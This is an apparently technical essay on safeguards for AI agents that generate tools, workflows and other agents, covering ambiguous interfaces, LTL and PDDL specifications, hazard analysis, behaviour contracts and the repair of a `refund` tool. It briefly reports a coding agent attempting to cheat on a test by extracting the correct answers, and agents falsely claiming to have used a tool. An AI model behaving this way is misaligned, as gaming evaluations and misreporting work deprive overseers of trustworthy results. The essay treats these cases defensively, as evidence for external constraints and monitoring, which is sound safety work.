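# Safeguards on what AI agents may generate: unambiguous interfaces and predictable behaviour

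## What generating agents produce and how a constraint limits it

A language model takes in text and returns text. On its own, it keeps nothing between requests and cannot act on anything. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model reads a goal and a record of past events, then proposes an action, such as a database search or a command. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: a goal, a memory that lasts across interactions, an interface to an environment, and a "policy generator". A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. An agent generates its policy as it works, whereas in older automation a developer writes the policy beforehand.

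Most agents choose among tools that people wrote. Some, called generating agents, also create new tools, message formats, screens, work plans or other agents while they work. An artefact is anything they produce that later runs, receives calls or is shown to a user. A safeguard on generation limits which artefacts agents can create or which of them take effect.

### The artefacts

The simplest artefact is a tool, which is a function with a name, some inputs and an output. Its interface is everything through which another program, agent or person uses it, including its promised effects as well as its names and types. A tool that an agent keeps for later tasks is close to what *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a skill. A skill has a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for when it has finished, and a callable interface (name, parameters,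 return type). A plan usually serves one session and is then discarded.

Agents that exchange data often enough settle on their own message format. A screen that an agent generates is also an interface, and its user expects each button to do what its label says. Agents can also generate workflows, which set out which steps run and in what order. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) covers FlowReasoner, a system that writes a new Python workflow for each user question.

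An agent can also produce other agents, in which case it is usually called a meta-agent. In *Confucius Code Agent* (2025), a developer describes the agent they want in plain language, for example a code-refactoring agent with read-only access to production settings. The meta-agent returns a form for specifying the code, limits and tests. Once the developer confirms the form, the meta-agent writes the new agent's configuration and prompts, connects its tools, tests it and proposes repairs. *Meta-Agent* (2026) generates a whole team of agents from a task description, including their roles, their dependencies and the steps that verify their work.

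### A whole agent in one function

An interface may fix very little of what an agent generates. In an early example, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) gave a meta-agent running on GPT-4 a framework of under 100 lines of Python, which handled model calls and prompt layout. The meta-agent had to supply one function, `forward`, which receives a task and returns an answer, but it could decide everything the function did in between. In one of the paper's sample functions, `forward` calls a model for a first answer, passes that answer to a second call with instructions to criticise it, and repeats up to five times or until the critic finds no fault.

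The search ran in a loop:

1. The meta-agent read an archive of earlier agents, which Hu and colleagues had seeded with hand-designed ones.
2. It described a new idea in words, wrote the code, and reviewed its own work twice for novelty and mistakes.
3. The program ran the new agent on validation questions. If the code crashed, the error message went back to the meta-agent for repair, up to five times.
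4. The agent entered the archive with its score, and the loop began again, for 25 or 30 rounds.

The resulting agents ran on GPT-3.5. On multilingual school mathematics, the best scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. On graduate science questions, the scores were 34.6% and 31.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same arrangement is still in use: a fixed outer function, unrestricted code inside it, and a score for selecting agents.

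The best agent from the runs on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, contains a bug that such an arrangement lets through. The agent drafts five solutions, collects feedback from simulated experts and refines the drafts. One line of its code is meant to remove repetition from the feedback. It splits the text into words, puts them in a Python set and joins them up again. The set drops repeats but also loses the word order, so the next model call receives a jumble of single words. The agent still scored 13.7%, against 8.0% for the best hand-designed rival (again with overlapping margins of error). A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that each part does what its code comment describes. Hu and colleagues ran all generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand.

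In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents from several companies 12 or 24 hours to write an agent with a single `solve` method, which takes numbered problems and a time limit and returns numbered answers. Of 39 pairings of a model with a subject area, 5 beat the average of the human-built baseline, though newer models may well do better. The variation between runs matters more for predictability. The standard deviation over three runs exceeded 0.1 in a third of the pairings, while no human baseline exceeded 0.053. On competition mathematics, agents written by Kimi K2.5 scored 0.317, 0.700 and 0.033. Several of the generated agents scored zero because they waited until the end to return any answers and ran out of time. The signature of `solve` includes the time limit but doesn't specify what happens to answers already computed.

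### One signature, several behaviours

Suppose a shop's support agent finds no tool for refunds and writes one, `refund(order, amount)`. A week later another agent sees the name and the two parameters and calls `refund("A17", 50)`. If the function passes the amount directly to a payment service that counts in cents, the customer gets 50 cents. If it first multiplies the amount by a hundred, the customer gets 50 euros. If the call times out, the caller can't tell whether the money has been sent and may try again. One version of the function would then pay twice, while another would detect the repeated request and do nothing, a property engineers call idempotence. Since the signature specifies neither the unit nor what happens on a retry, it fits four different tools.

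An interface is ambiguous when two competent readers can both comply with it and behave differently. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give a formal version for code. Let 𝕀(R) be the set of plausible interpretations of a requirement R, and let F_I(x) be the output that interpretation I calls for on input x. Then R is ambiguous if

∃ I, I′ ∈ 𝕀(R) and an input x such that F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x).

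One of their examples is an instruction to remove duplicate occurrences from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], code that follows one reading returns [1, 3, 5], and code that follows another returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. For `refund`, a single call is enough to tell whether the amount is in euros or cents. But a version that wrongly pays twice behaves the same on the first call as one that pays only once, so both pass a test that calls the function once. To tell them apart, the input x has to be a sequence of calls.

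A schema is a machine-readable description of the permitted shape of data. If it only requires `order` to be text and `amount` to be a number, it leaves open what unit `amount` is in and whether one request can move money more than once. A contract can settle both questions by adding to the interface the conditions that must hold before and after a call, for instance that `amount` is a whole number of cents and that one request moves money at most once.

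Yang and colleagues also measured how models behave when a requirement is ambiguous. They rewrote ordinary programming tasks so that each allowed at least two readings, had each model write five programs per requirement, and counted the pairs of programs whose test results differed. On the tasks from one standard benchmark, the share of conflicting pairs for GPT-4 rose from 14% with the original requirements to 28% with the ambiguous ones. For DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 7% to 17%. GPT-4 therefore contradicted itself fairly often even when the requirements were clear. The models date from 2023 to January 2025, so these are not today's rates. Asking the models to spot the ambiguity helped little, and about half of the requirements they flagged were clear.

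Samples from one model can all agree on one reading of an ambiguous description, so checking for disagreement between them does not reliably detect ambiguity. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) gives an example. A description could mean either deleting every connection that appears more than once or keeping the first occurrence of each and deleting the later ones. All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for it behaved alike and followed the wrong reading, although the prompt included a worked example of the right one. Such agreement may only reflect the model's usual interpretation, and the next agent to call the tool, or the customer, may read the description differently.

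### Predictable does not mean deterministic

From here on, "predictable" behaviour means behaviour whose outcomes stay within a set that someone stated in advance. For the shop, the set might contain two outcomes: the customer receives the amount due exactly once, or no money moves and the case goes to an employee. The agent may look things up in any order and word its emails in any way, as long as the case ends in one of these outcomes.

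A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping an agent's behaviour within the set of acceptable results. A `refund` that always pays a hundredth of the right sum is deterministic, but its result is always outside that set. Determinism can also make an agent less reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) removed the randomness from the decoding of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Reliability rose for OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 but fell for a Qwen model.

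*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictability" differently, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. It treats repeatability separately, as "consistency", which it measures by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the underpaying `refund` would get the top score.

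A constraint can fix some steps and leave others free. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) describes a protocol in which a validator, itself a model, must examine each task before it goes to an agent. The validator's verdict can vary from run to run, but validation always takes place, and a fixed rule turns each verdict into a decision to proceed, escalate or halt. The paper compares this to a type system, which rules out one class of errors without making a program correct. The argument rests on the protocol's design, but it is sound within that limit.

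### Verifying the generator

Foster contrasts agents with Kubernetes operators, programs that keep a group of servers in a stated configuration by applying known corrective steps. Engineers can read and test those steps before deployment. When an agent writes its policy at run time, they can't read the policy in advance, so they have to verify the generator and everything it might write.

How far this applies depends on when the artefact is generated. If the support agent writes `refund` once and the shop then freezes the code, `refund` is an ordinary program and ordinary tests apply. Hu and colleagues' search also produced fixed agents, so they could test each one on up to 800 fresh questions. FlowReasoner writes a new workflow for each query, which can be tested only if there is time for a check before it runs. Engineers can test earlier workflows to learn what the generator tends to produce,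 but those tests cannot establish with certainty how a new workflow will behave.

Planning software has built its plans at run time for decades, but Foster argues that a classical planner works from a model written by engineers that lists the states, the actions and what each action changes. An agent has to work out while acting what a tool will do and whether the effect is reversible. Foster treats the difference as one of degree, on a scale from fixed procedure to open-ended generator, which seems right.

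Formally, a generator Π must produce only policies under which every reachable state lies in a safe set. Foster thinks proving this directly is likely to be intractable, or to succeed only vacuously. He proposes instead to enforce the important conditions outside the generator, in a mechanism small enough to verify. In the shop, the payment account could block any refund that brings the total refunded for an order above what the customer paid, so nobody would have to read `refund` to be sure that this limit holds.

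There is some evidence that such constraints work. In Lu and colleagues' trials, an auditing agent flagged five runs in which a coding agent had tried to cheat, in one case by extracting the correct answers. The answers were kept in a separate container behind access controls, and no flagged run gained any test score from the attempt. But constraints don't prevent every error. A cap on refunds stops overpayments, but it doesn't stop an agent from refunding 50 cents to a customer who is owed 50 euros.

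### The two errors of a constraint

Any constraint sorts candidate artefacts into those it accepts and those it rejects. It is sound if it accepts only artefacts that meet the requirement, and complete if it accepts every artefact that does. Either property is of little use alone, because a constraint that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Take some invented numbers. An agent writes 100 candidate versions of `refund`, and the shop would want 80 of them. A constraint accepts 70.

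| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Unwanted | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The constraint is neither sound (4 bad versions pass) nor complete (14 good ones are lost), but it has reduced the share of bad versions among those in use from 20% to 5.7%. The 4 bad versions reduce predictability, and the loss of the 14 good ones reduces capability, meaning what the system can accomplish. A stricter version of the same check will usually trade capability for predictability, because it passes fewer bad versions but rejects more good ones. A better check, one that draws on more information about the artefact, can reduce both errors.

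The two errors may not be equally serious. Four tools that pay out wrongly may cost a shop more than fourteen it never got to use. The lost output may also have been worth little. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which human-curated skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3. On that evidence, a rule that blocked all self-written skills would not have reduced success on average, though some individual skills may have been worth having.

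Rejection does less harm if the agent can try again. With the numbers above and up to five independent attempts, all five would be rejected with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. About 94% of tasks would end with a wanted tool, compared with 66% after a single attempt. The share ending with a bad tool would also rise, from 4% to 5.7%, because each retry is another chance to accept one. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a model that misreads a description the same way 20 times out of 20 gains nothing from retrying.

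### Where a safeguard can act

There are four points at which a safeguard can step in, and they differ in how much it has to go on.

- Before generation, people or programs can fix what the artefact must do. For `refund` that means a specification, a statement precise enough to check, with the currency unit and the rule for repeated calls in it. At this point there is no code to examine.
- During generation, constrained decoding can remove at each step the tokens (the word fragments a model emits one at a time) that would break a formal rule. This can guarantee that `amount` has an integer type. It cannot tell whether the integer stands for cents.
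- After generation and before use, a checker can read the finished code and a test can run it, including with two identical calls in a row. This is also the point for catching security holes in self-made tools.
- At run time, a monitor outside the model can examine each proposed payment with the actual order and the actual sum in view, and object capabilities (unforgeable program values without which code cannot perform a given effect) can keep `refund` away from everything but the payment service.

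A check at the last point has the most information available but leaves the least room to recover. By the time a monitor blocks the payment, the agent may already have marked the order as refunded and written to the customer.

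## Writing requirements as specifications a machine can check

Suppose the shop's refund policy reads: "Check the customer's identity before paying a refund, pay what is due once, and hand the case to an employee if that isn't possible." A new employee could follow this, but a program can check an agent against it only after someone has rewritten it in a language where each expression has one fixed meaning. None of the usual languages can easily express the whole policy.

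### What each language can express

| Language | What it can state about a refund | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | `amount` is a positive whole number | Anything that depends on earlier events |
| Pre- and postconditions | Before the call a refund is due; after it, the balance has fallen by exactly `amount` | The order of events, unless the program records them in its state |
| Linear temporal logic | The identity check comes before the payment | Sums of money |
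| PDDL, a planning language | Which actions exist, what each one needs and changes, and which end state the shop wants | In its basic form, sums of money and rules about the route to the goal |
| Rule language | If the agent proposes a payment above 100 euros, ask an employee | Events and conditions that its designers did not provide for |
| Prose constitution | Treat customers fairly | A test that settles whether a given run complied |

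Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of states. In each state, simple statements such as `pay` (money moves on this order) and `verified` (the identity check has succeeded) are either true or false. Four operators relate the states to one another:

- G p, "always p": p holds now and in every later state.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or in some later state.
- X p, "next p": p holds in the following state.
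- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that.

With `due` for a refund that the shop owes and `handover` for a case that goes to an employee, the policy becomes three formulas:

G(pay → verified)

G(pay → ¬X F pay)

G(due → F(pay ∨ handover))

The first allows payment only once the check has succeeded. The second allows at most one payment. The third requires every refund that falls due to end in a payment or a handover. The first rule could also use "until", as ¬pay U verified, but that version is stricter. Because p U q requires q to happen at some point, a customer who left before the identity check would break the rule even though no money had moved.

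None of the formulas restricts the amount, so a payment of 50 cents to a customer who is owed 50 euros satisfies all three. A safe fix is to add a separate statement, `exact`, meaning that the sum paid is the sum due, and a fourth formula, G(pay → exact). Redefining `pay` as "the exact sum due has moved" would be less safe, because a payment of the wrong sum would no longer count as `pay`, and the agent could send it to an unverified stranger without breaking the first rule. Ordinary code still has to work out whether `exact` is true.

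Linear temporal logic (LTL) originally described programs that run forever. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, uses a variant for finite runs, in which "eventually" means "before the run ends". A monitor can therefore catch a broken "always" rule at the step that breaks it, but can't report a broken "eventually" rule until the run is over. Of the 38 studies in the review, 13 use temporal logic, making it the most common formal basis.

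The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a small world for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A domain file lists the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Each action a has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. As Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) set out in *Planetarium*, it turns a state s into

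γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A refund action could require `verified(customer)` and `refund_due(order)`, add `refunded(order)` and delete `refund_due(order)`. Since the action deletes a fact it requires, no valid plan can use it twice on the same order unless another action makes the refund due again. This guarantee applies only to the world as described to the planner. If a real payment goes through but the request times out, the agent's record may still contain `refund_due`, which permits a second refund. PDDL 2.1 extends the language with numbers and time.

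Rule languages such as AgentSpec pair an event with a response, such as blocking or logging it, so people can read each rule separately. Prose constitutions, which some developers use to train models, can cover matters like tact that nobody knows how to express as a formula. But Dantas and colleagues note that two of a constitution's principles may conflict, and that no procedure can prove a model complied with either.

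### Deriving rules from possible losses

A shop that has a specification language still has to work out which rules it needs. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) look for these rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis common in aviation. STPA concentrates on accidents that arise from the interaction of parts, including when each part works as designed.

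Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the colleague, even though all three tools work correctly.

The analysis starts with the people whom the agent affects, here the user and the other attendees. Analysts ask what each of them values and turn each value into a possible loss, so that privacy becomes the disclosure of private information. They then trace which behaviour could cause the loss, decide whether it is serious enough to address, and write a requirement. The calendar agent ends up with two, which Doshi and colleagues refine into checkable specifications:

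1. No email may contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient, and information derived from private data is at least as private as its source.
2. After each change to an event, the agent must directly send one email to every attendee.

The first concerns where information came from and where it goes, so it needs labels that travel with the data. The second is a temporal rule that LTL can express. For enforcement, the paper sorts actions and data flows into those the system denies, requires, permits without asking, or permits only after the user confirms.

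Rules that come from different losses can conflict. One cautious option in the paper is to block all email once the agent has read the calendar. The second specification requires an email when a meeting is moved, so under both rules an agent that has read the calendar would no longer be able to move a meeting. A team could find such a conflict by having a checker search for at least one useful run that satisfies all the rules.

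Doshi and colleagues did something similar in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser examines every run up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser found runs that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and useful runs such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying the attendees were still possible. This preliminary result concerns a model of the agent and assumes that privacy labels are correct. The paper proposes that tool providers supply these labels.

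### A contract for an agent's behaviour

Hazard analysis mostly yields prohibitions and duties. An agent also needs to know what counts as a good result and how much it has to know before acting. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, puts all of this in one document by adapting Design by Contract, Bertrand Meyer's method of attaching pre- and postconditions to software. A behaviour contract has five parts, b = (C, I, A, V, G):

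- C, the context, covers the caller's authority, the state of the session and the evidence that the agent must have. For a refund, the evidence would include the order and its payment history.
- I, the input domain, covers the requests or events that the contract applies to.
- A is the class of acceptable outcomes. Any member will do, including a justified refusal or a handover.
- V is the procedure that grades a run as pass, fail or indeterminate, using code for whatever code can decide and a model for the rest. An indeterminate verdict on a safety rule counts as a failure.
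- G, the operating envelope, limits time, cost and tool calls and contains the absolute prohibitions.

Predictable behaviour requires a stated set of outcomes, which Part A supplies. Each rule has a permanent number, and tests, run-time policies and logs refer to the rule by that number. The rules never refer to the tests, policies or logs, so an engineer can rename a tool without editing the contract.

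Song's most useful distinction is between missing evidence and a verified negative. If the support agent's check for an earlier refund times out and the program treats the failure as "no refund found", it can pay a second time. Under the contract, each required piece of evidence has one of four statuses: resolved with a value, empty match, lookup error or stale. Unless every item is resolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name what is missing. A search of this year's refunds that finds nothing doesn't prove that the shop paid none last year, so the contract's owner has to decide for each source whether an empty match means "no".

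Song tested the rule on a function that divides a demand for electrical power between two data centres. The demand was 600 kW, one site had 400 kW free, and the record for the other was missing. The baseline used a common programming shortcut that replaces a missing value with zero, so it allocated 400 kW and reported an unverified shortage of 200 kW. The version written to the contract returned "insufficient evidence" and named the site whose record was missing. When the record existed and showed zero, both versions correctly reported the shortage.

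That test did not involve a language model. Song's second case, an agent that approves product reviews, uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. The paper states that neither case is a controlled experiment, and it claims no measured improvement in agents from using contracts. However, the power example shows that code can enforce the distinction with little overhead.

### Translating prose into formulas

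Few shop managers write LTL, but a language model could translate the policy for them. Planetarium tests this kind of translation for PDDL. A model reads a description of a task and writes the problem file for a domain whose actions are already fixed. Many different files can describe the same problem, so comparing the model's file with a reference line by line could mark a correct file wrong. Zuo and colleagues instead turn both files into graphs of objects and facts, add any facts that every reachable goal state must contain, and look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical. Their algorithm does this efficiently for three toy domains, including block stacking.

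Without examples, GPT-4o wrote files that were syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but correct in only 24.8%. In roughly 70% of cases, a planner could therefore have produced a valid plan for the wrong problem. Dantas and colleagues report 34.2% for the best fine-tuned model. These figures date from 2024 and are now of historical interest.

These findings are weak evidence even as a historical record. Dantas and colleagues grade them using GRADE, a scheme from medicine that lowers a claim's certainty rating for weaknesses such as a narrow test domain or a single supporting study. Seven of the review's nine principal claims, including the PDDL claim, are rated "Very Low", the bottom of four levels. The other two are rated "Moderate", including the claim that models write syntactically correct LTL more than 90% of the time.

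One person selected the review's 38 studies from 71 records, found in six databases in May 2026. In September, three of its authors screened the results of a repeated search. They agreed well (a Fleiss' κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed. They also judged three of the included studies out of scope because those concern translation into temporal logic in general, with no agent making plans. Much of the review's evidence on LTL comes from these three.

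Results from 2026 vary widely by task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) checked each generated file in several ways. The file had to be syntactically valid and use only the objects and facts that the domain allows. A planner had to solve it, a separate program had to validate the plan, and a second model call had to find no mismatch with the description. A file that failed went back for repair up to twice. In the main experiments, which used GPT-4.1 mini, files that passed every check still often differed from the reference. Runs with the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, most of all in PDDL 2.1. Some of those differences may be harmless, because where no equivalence check like Planetarium's exists, Rosa and colleagues compare the files fact by fact, which counts a different but equally good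 description as a mismatch.

Current models do well on a narrower task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood of the company Filuta AI gave six models goals that video-game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%. Much of the difference from the Planetarium results is probably because these models had to produce only the goal, whereas Planetarium also requires the objects and the starting state.

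The findings on LTL vary just as much. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system whose formulas are syntactically correct in 93.7% of cases. Of all its output, 86.2% also passes checks that some run can satisfy the formula and that the formula isn't trivial, but only 27.8% means the same as the reference. General models from 2024 did worse on the same test, matching the reference's meaning in 15.4% of cases or fewer. Yet in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), contemporary models given a few examples in the prompt translated most requirements perfectly or nearly so. They repeatedly had trouble with some requirements, and in one of these they often reversed the if-then.

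The complexity of the target formula explains part of this. According to *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), translation succeeds less often as formulas get larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested, while the length of the English text has a less consistent effect. A rule with one trigger and one response is therefore a reasonable candidate for automatic translation, but a refund policy with nested exceptions is a poor one, even if it is short.

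### How a wrong formula gives a clean verdict

A checker compares behaviour with the formula it receives, so if the formula is wrong, it can work correctly and still report "no violation" for a run that breaks the policy. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. The table compares the correct identity rule with two mistranslations. In each run, `verified` stays true once the check has succeeded, and `pay` is true only at the moment of payment.

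| Run | Correct: G(pay → verified) | Reversed: G(verified → pay) | Weakened: G(pay → F verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then pay | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Check, no refund due | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Pay, then check | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Pay, no check | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The reversed formula accepts only the worst run, the one with no identity check. In that run `verified` is never true, so the rule never applies and the run can't break it. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It also occurs when a correct formula uses a name that doesn't appear in the log, such as `refund_paid` for an event the payment service records as `pay`.

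Somebody would soon notice the reversed formula, because it blocks every proper refund. The weakened formula is more dangerous because it lets the agent pay a stranger and check the identity afterwards, but still accepts both proper runs, so no one has reason to complain. It would also pass the kind of checks that *NeuroNL2LTL* applies, since it is well formed, satisfiable and not trivial.

Pre- and postconditions have the same problem. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports verification success rates of 83–95% for specifications that DeepSeek, GPT-5 and OLMo3 wrote for C programs. Those rates measure whether the code meets the specification, not whether the specification expresses what anyone wanted, and weak specifications are easier to prove. Almost any version of a `refund` function would satisfy a postcondition that only requires the new balance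 to be a number, including a version that pays twice.

### Finding errors in a specification

One remedy is to settle ambiguities with the user before fixing the formula. Dantas and colleagues report that accuracy on LTL rose from 44.4% to 86.11% with nl2spec, a tool that does this through dialogue. This approach requires the user to know the answers and the model to ask the right questions. Yang and colleagues found that models are poor at recognising ambiguous requirements, which suggests that they will fail to ask some of those questions.

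Hierarchical decomposition splits a long requirement into simpler ones and translates each separately. This should help because models do better on small formulas, and Dantas and colleagues report that it reduces errors but does not eliminate them. They found no study with an error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. The translated parts also have to combine correctly. "Pay once" and "retry if the payment fails" are both easy to translate, but how they combine depends on whether a timeout counts as a failure.

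A team can also generate two translations and have a program search for a run that one accepts and the other rejects. For the correct and weakened formulas above, the search would return "pay, then check", and someone could decide whether to allow it. Dantas and colleagues propose feeding such runs back to the model in a loop, but say this has not been studied. The search cannot detect a misreading that both translations share.

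Mutation tests check directly for rules that are too weak. The tester takes behaviour known to be correct, makes faulty copies of it ("mutants"), and checks whether the specification rejects each one. For the refund policy, the mutants might skip the identity check, move it after the payment, pay twice or pay a hundredth of the sum. The weakened formula would accept the mutant that pays before checking identity, and none of the three formulas in the original LTL policy would catch the underpayment. Any mutant that breaks the policy but is accepted reveals a gap in the specification. The method finds only the gaps that the chosen mutants expose, and it does not detect rules that are too strict, so the tester also needs correct runs that the specification must accept.

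All of these methods eventually need a person who knows what the shop wants. Beg and colleagues propose recording which requirement each formula came from and how it changed, so that an expert can compare the formula with the requirement. When experts label test cases, Song has at least two of them label a sample independently and treats persistent disagreement as a sign that the rule is ambiguous. Reviewers may still approve a formula because it looks plausible, especially if they rarely read logic. Showing them example runs is probably better, because a shop manager who has never heard of LTL can say at once whether an agent may pay first and check the customer's identity later.

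## Giving generated tools one clear meaning

An agent that calls a tool such as `refund` seldom reads the tool's code. The program around the model sends the model the customer's request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a prose description and a schema for the inputs. The model replies with a tool's name and a set of arguments. The tool's interface therefore has to include the shop's refund policy.

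Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, describe a tool as ⟨name, description, schema, implementation⟩. The model sees everything except the implementation. For a request q, it picks the tool

t* = argmax P(tᵢ | q, nameᵢ, descriptionᵢ, schemaᵢ).

A model can therefore prefer one of two tools that run identical code, or treat two tools as interchangeable when one of them makes a payment twice. It can also fail to call any tool when a suitable one exists. Even when it chooses the right tool, it can send the wrong arguments or misread the result.

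### Kinds of ambiguity

Wang and colleagues studied 10,831 public servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets agents find and call other people's tools. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare tool descriptions with the code behind them and sort the defects into 18 types. The table groups the most relevant types.

| Ambiguity | Example from the shop | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
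| Overlapping tools | `refund` and `return_payment` seem to do the same job | 7,894 repeated names, 3,572 confusing accounts of what a tool does |
| Unclear inputs | `amount` could be in cents or euros | 3,449 wrong parameter meanings, 1,285 parameters with no description |
| Unstated side effects | `refund` also cancels the order | 773 |
| Undefined results and errors | After a timeout, the money may or may not have moved | 3,093 return values with no description |
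| Mismatch with the code | The description promises to catch repeated requests, but the code pays again | 931 behaviours missing from the description, 572 described behaviours missing from the code |

These counts are rough, because a small model did the labelling and the servers date from March 2025. The count of repeated names also overstates the problem, since two servers that both offer `read_file` cause confusion only when one agent connects to both.

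Wang and colleagues then tested how descriptions affect selection. They replaced tool names with random identifiers, so GPT-4o-mini had to choose by description, and ran 1,000 requests across ten types of server. Clearly describing what a tool does and when to use it raised the tool's selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. An accurate description raised it from 7.1% to 15.9%, a complete one from 8.4% to 14.3%, and a concise one from 9.1% to 10.6%. With short requests such as "Read file", the description of the tool's function mattered most. Completeness mattered more when the request was detailed.

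The result for accuracy needs careful interpretation because the model couldn't see the code, so it couldn't tell which descriptions were accurate. It probably responded to the precise parameter details that accurate descriptions contain. If so, a precise but false description might work just as well.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues rewrote the description of one of five real servers with the same function, and the model chose that server for 72% of requests. They compare this with the 20% expected from random choice rather than with the server's share before the rewrite, so it is unclear how much the rewrite helped. Still, an agent that writes persuasive descriptions could attract calls to a badly written tool.

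*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) links weak tool descriptions to further errors, such as skipping a required tool or falsely claiming to have used one. Bousetouane reports that the quality of tool schemas predicts how well agents use tools. However, his better test conditions also had clearer roles and better source material, so the effect of the schemas is hard to isolate. He is also affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose evaluation software the study used.

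### Repairing `refund`

The original signature, `refund(order, amount)`, leaves most of these questions open. The shop can settle them one at a time.

1. **Purpose and side effects.** The description becomes: "Pays back money for one order to the original payment method. Use only when a refund is due. Does not cancel the order or write to the customer." This separates the tool from `cancel_order` and `issue_voucher`.
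2. **Integer cents.** `amount` becomes `amount_cents`, a whole number. The value 5000 now means 50 euros and nothing else. A caller that overlooks the new name and sends 50 still passes the schema.
3. **Currency.** A required field, `currency`, accepts only `EUR`. If the shop later sells in Swiss francs, nobody has to guess which currency an old tool assumes.
4. **Permitted range.** `amount_cents` must lie between 1 and 50,000. Without the lower limit, one programmer might treat −5000 as an error and another might charge the customer 50 euros.
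5. **A key against double payment.** Each refund case gets a `request_id`. The first call with a given key pays and stores the result, and any later call with the same key returns the stored result. An empty key is an error, and so is an old key with a different order or amount.
6. **Precondition.** The customer has passed the identity check, a refund is due on this order, and `amount_cents` equals the sum due. This catches the caller that sent 50 for 50 euros. A fixed schema can't do so, because the sum due differs from order to order.
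7. **Postcondition.** After a successful call, the payment records contain exactly one payment with this `request_id`, for this order and this amount. An implementation that pays twice breaks the condition, and so does one that pays a hundredth of the sum.
8. **Results.** The tool returns `paid`, `rejected` or `unknown`. `rejected` guarantees that no money moved. After `unknown`, the caller may try again with the same key or hand the case to an employee.

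The tool must look up the key before it checks the precondition. Otherwise, once the first call has paid the refund, a retry would fail the precondition because no refund is due, and the tool would return `rejected` even though the customer has the money.

`refund` must also pass the key to the payment service, because if it pays and then crashes before storing the result, its own list of used keys won't include the payment. The shop should assign one key per refund case, since the key gives no protection if an agent invents a new one for each retry. Even then, two agents might open separate cases for the same order and both pass the precondition before either pays. To prevent this, the payment system must perform the check and the payment as one indivisible operation.

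These restrictions make the tool somewhat less capable. An employee who wants to give a customer 10 euros as a goodwill gesture can't use the repaired tool, because no refund is due. The shop would need another tool with its own contract.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

The first four repairs mostly help agents to form a valid call. In March 2026, Sigdel and Baral, in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested how much this achieves. They gave a model software problems to diagnose with tools for searching logs, reading files, running tests and changing code. The tools came with one of three interfaces:

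- a prose description of each tool
- a JSON Schema, which is a widely used machine-readable format
- the same JSON Schema, plus structured error messages that pointed to the faulty field.

Sigdel and Baral generated the prose and the schemas from the same underlying contract, so every interface contained the same information. They distinguished interface misuse (calls that break the input rules) from semantic misuse (valid calls that don't help with the task). They specified acceptable sequences of calls for each task and counted any valid call that fitted none of them as semantic misuse.

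The study used one model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on eight tasks. Each run allowed 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. There were 276 runs after excluding 12 that timed out.

| Mean per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with structured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

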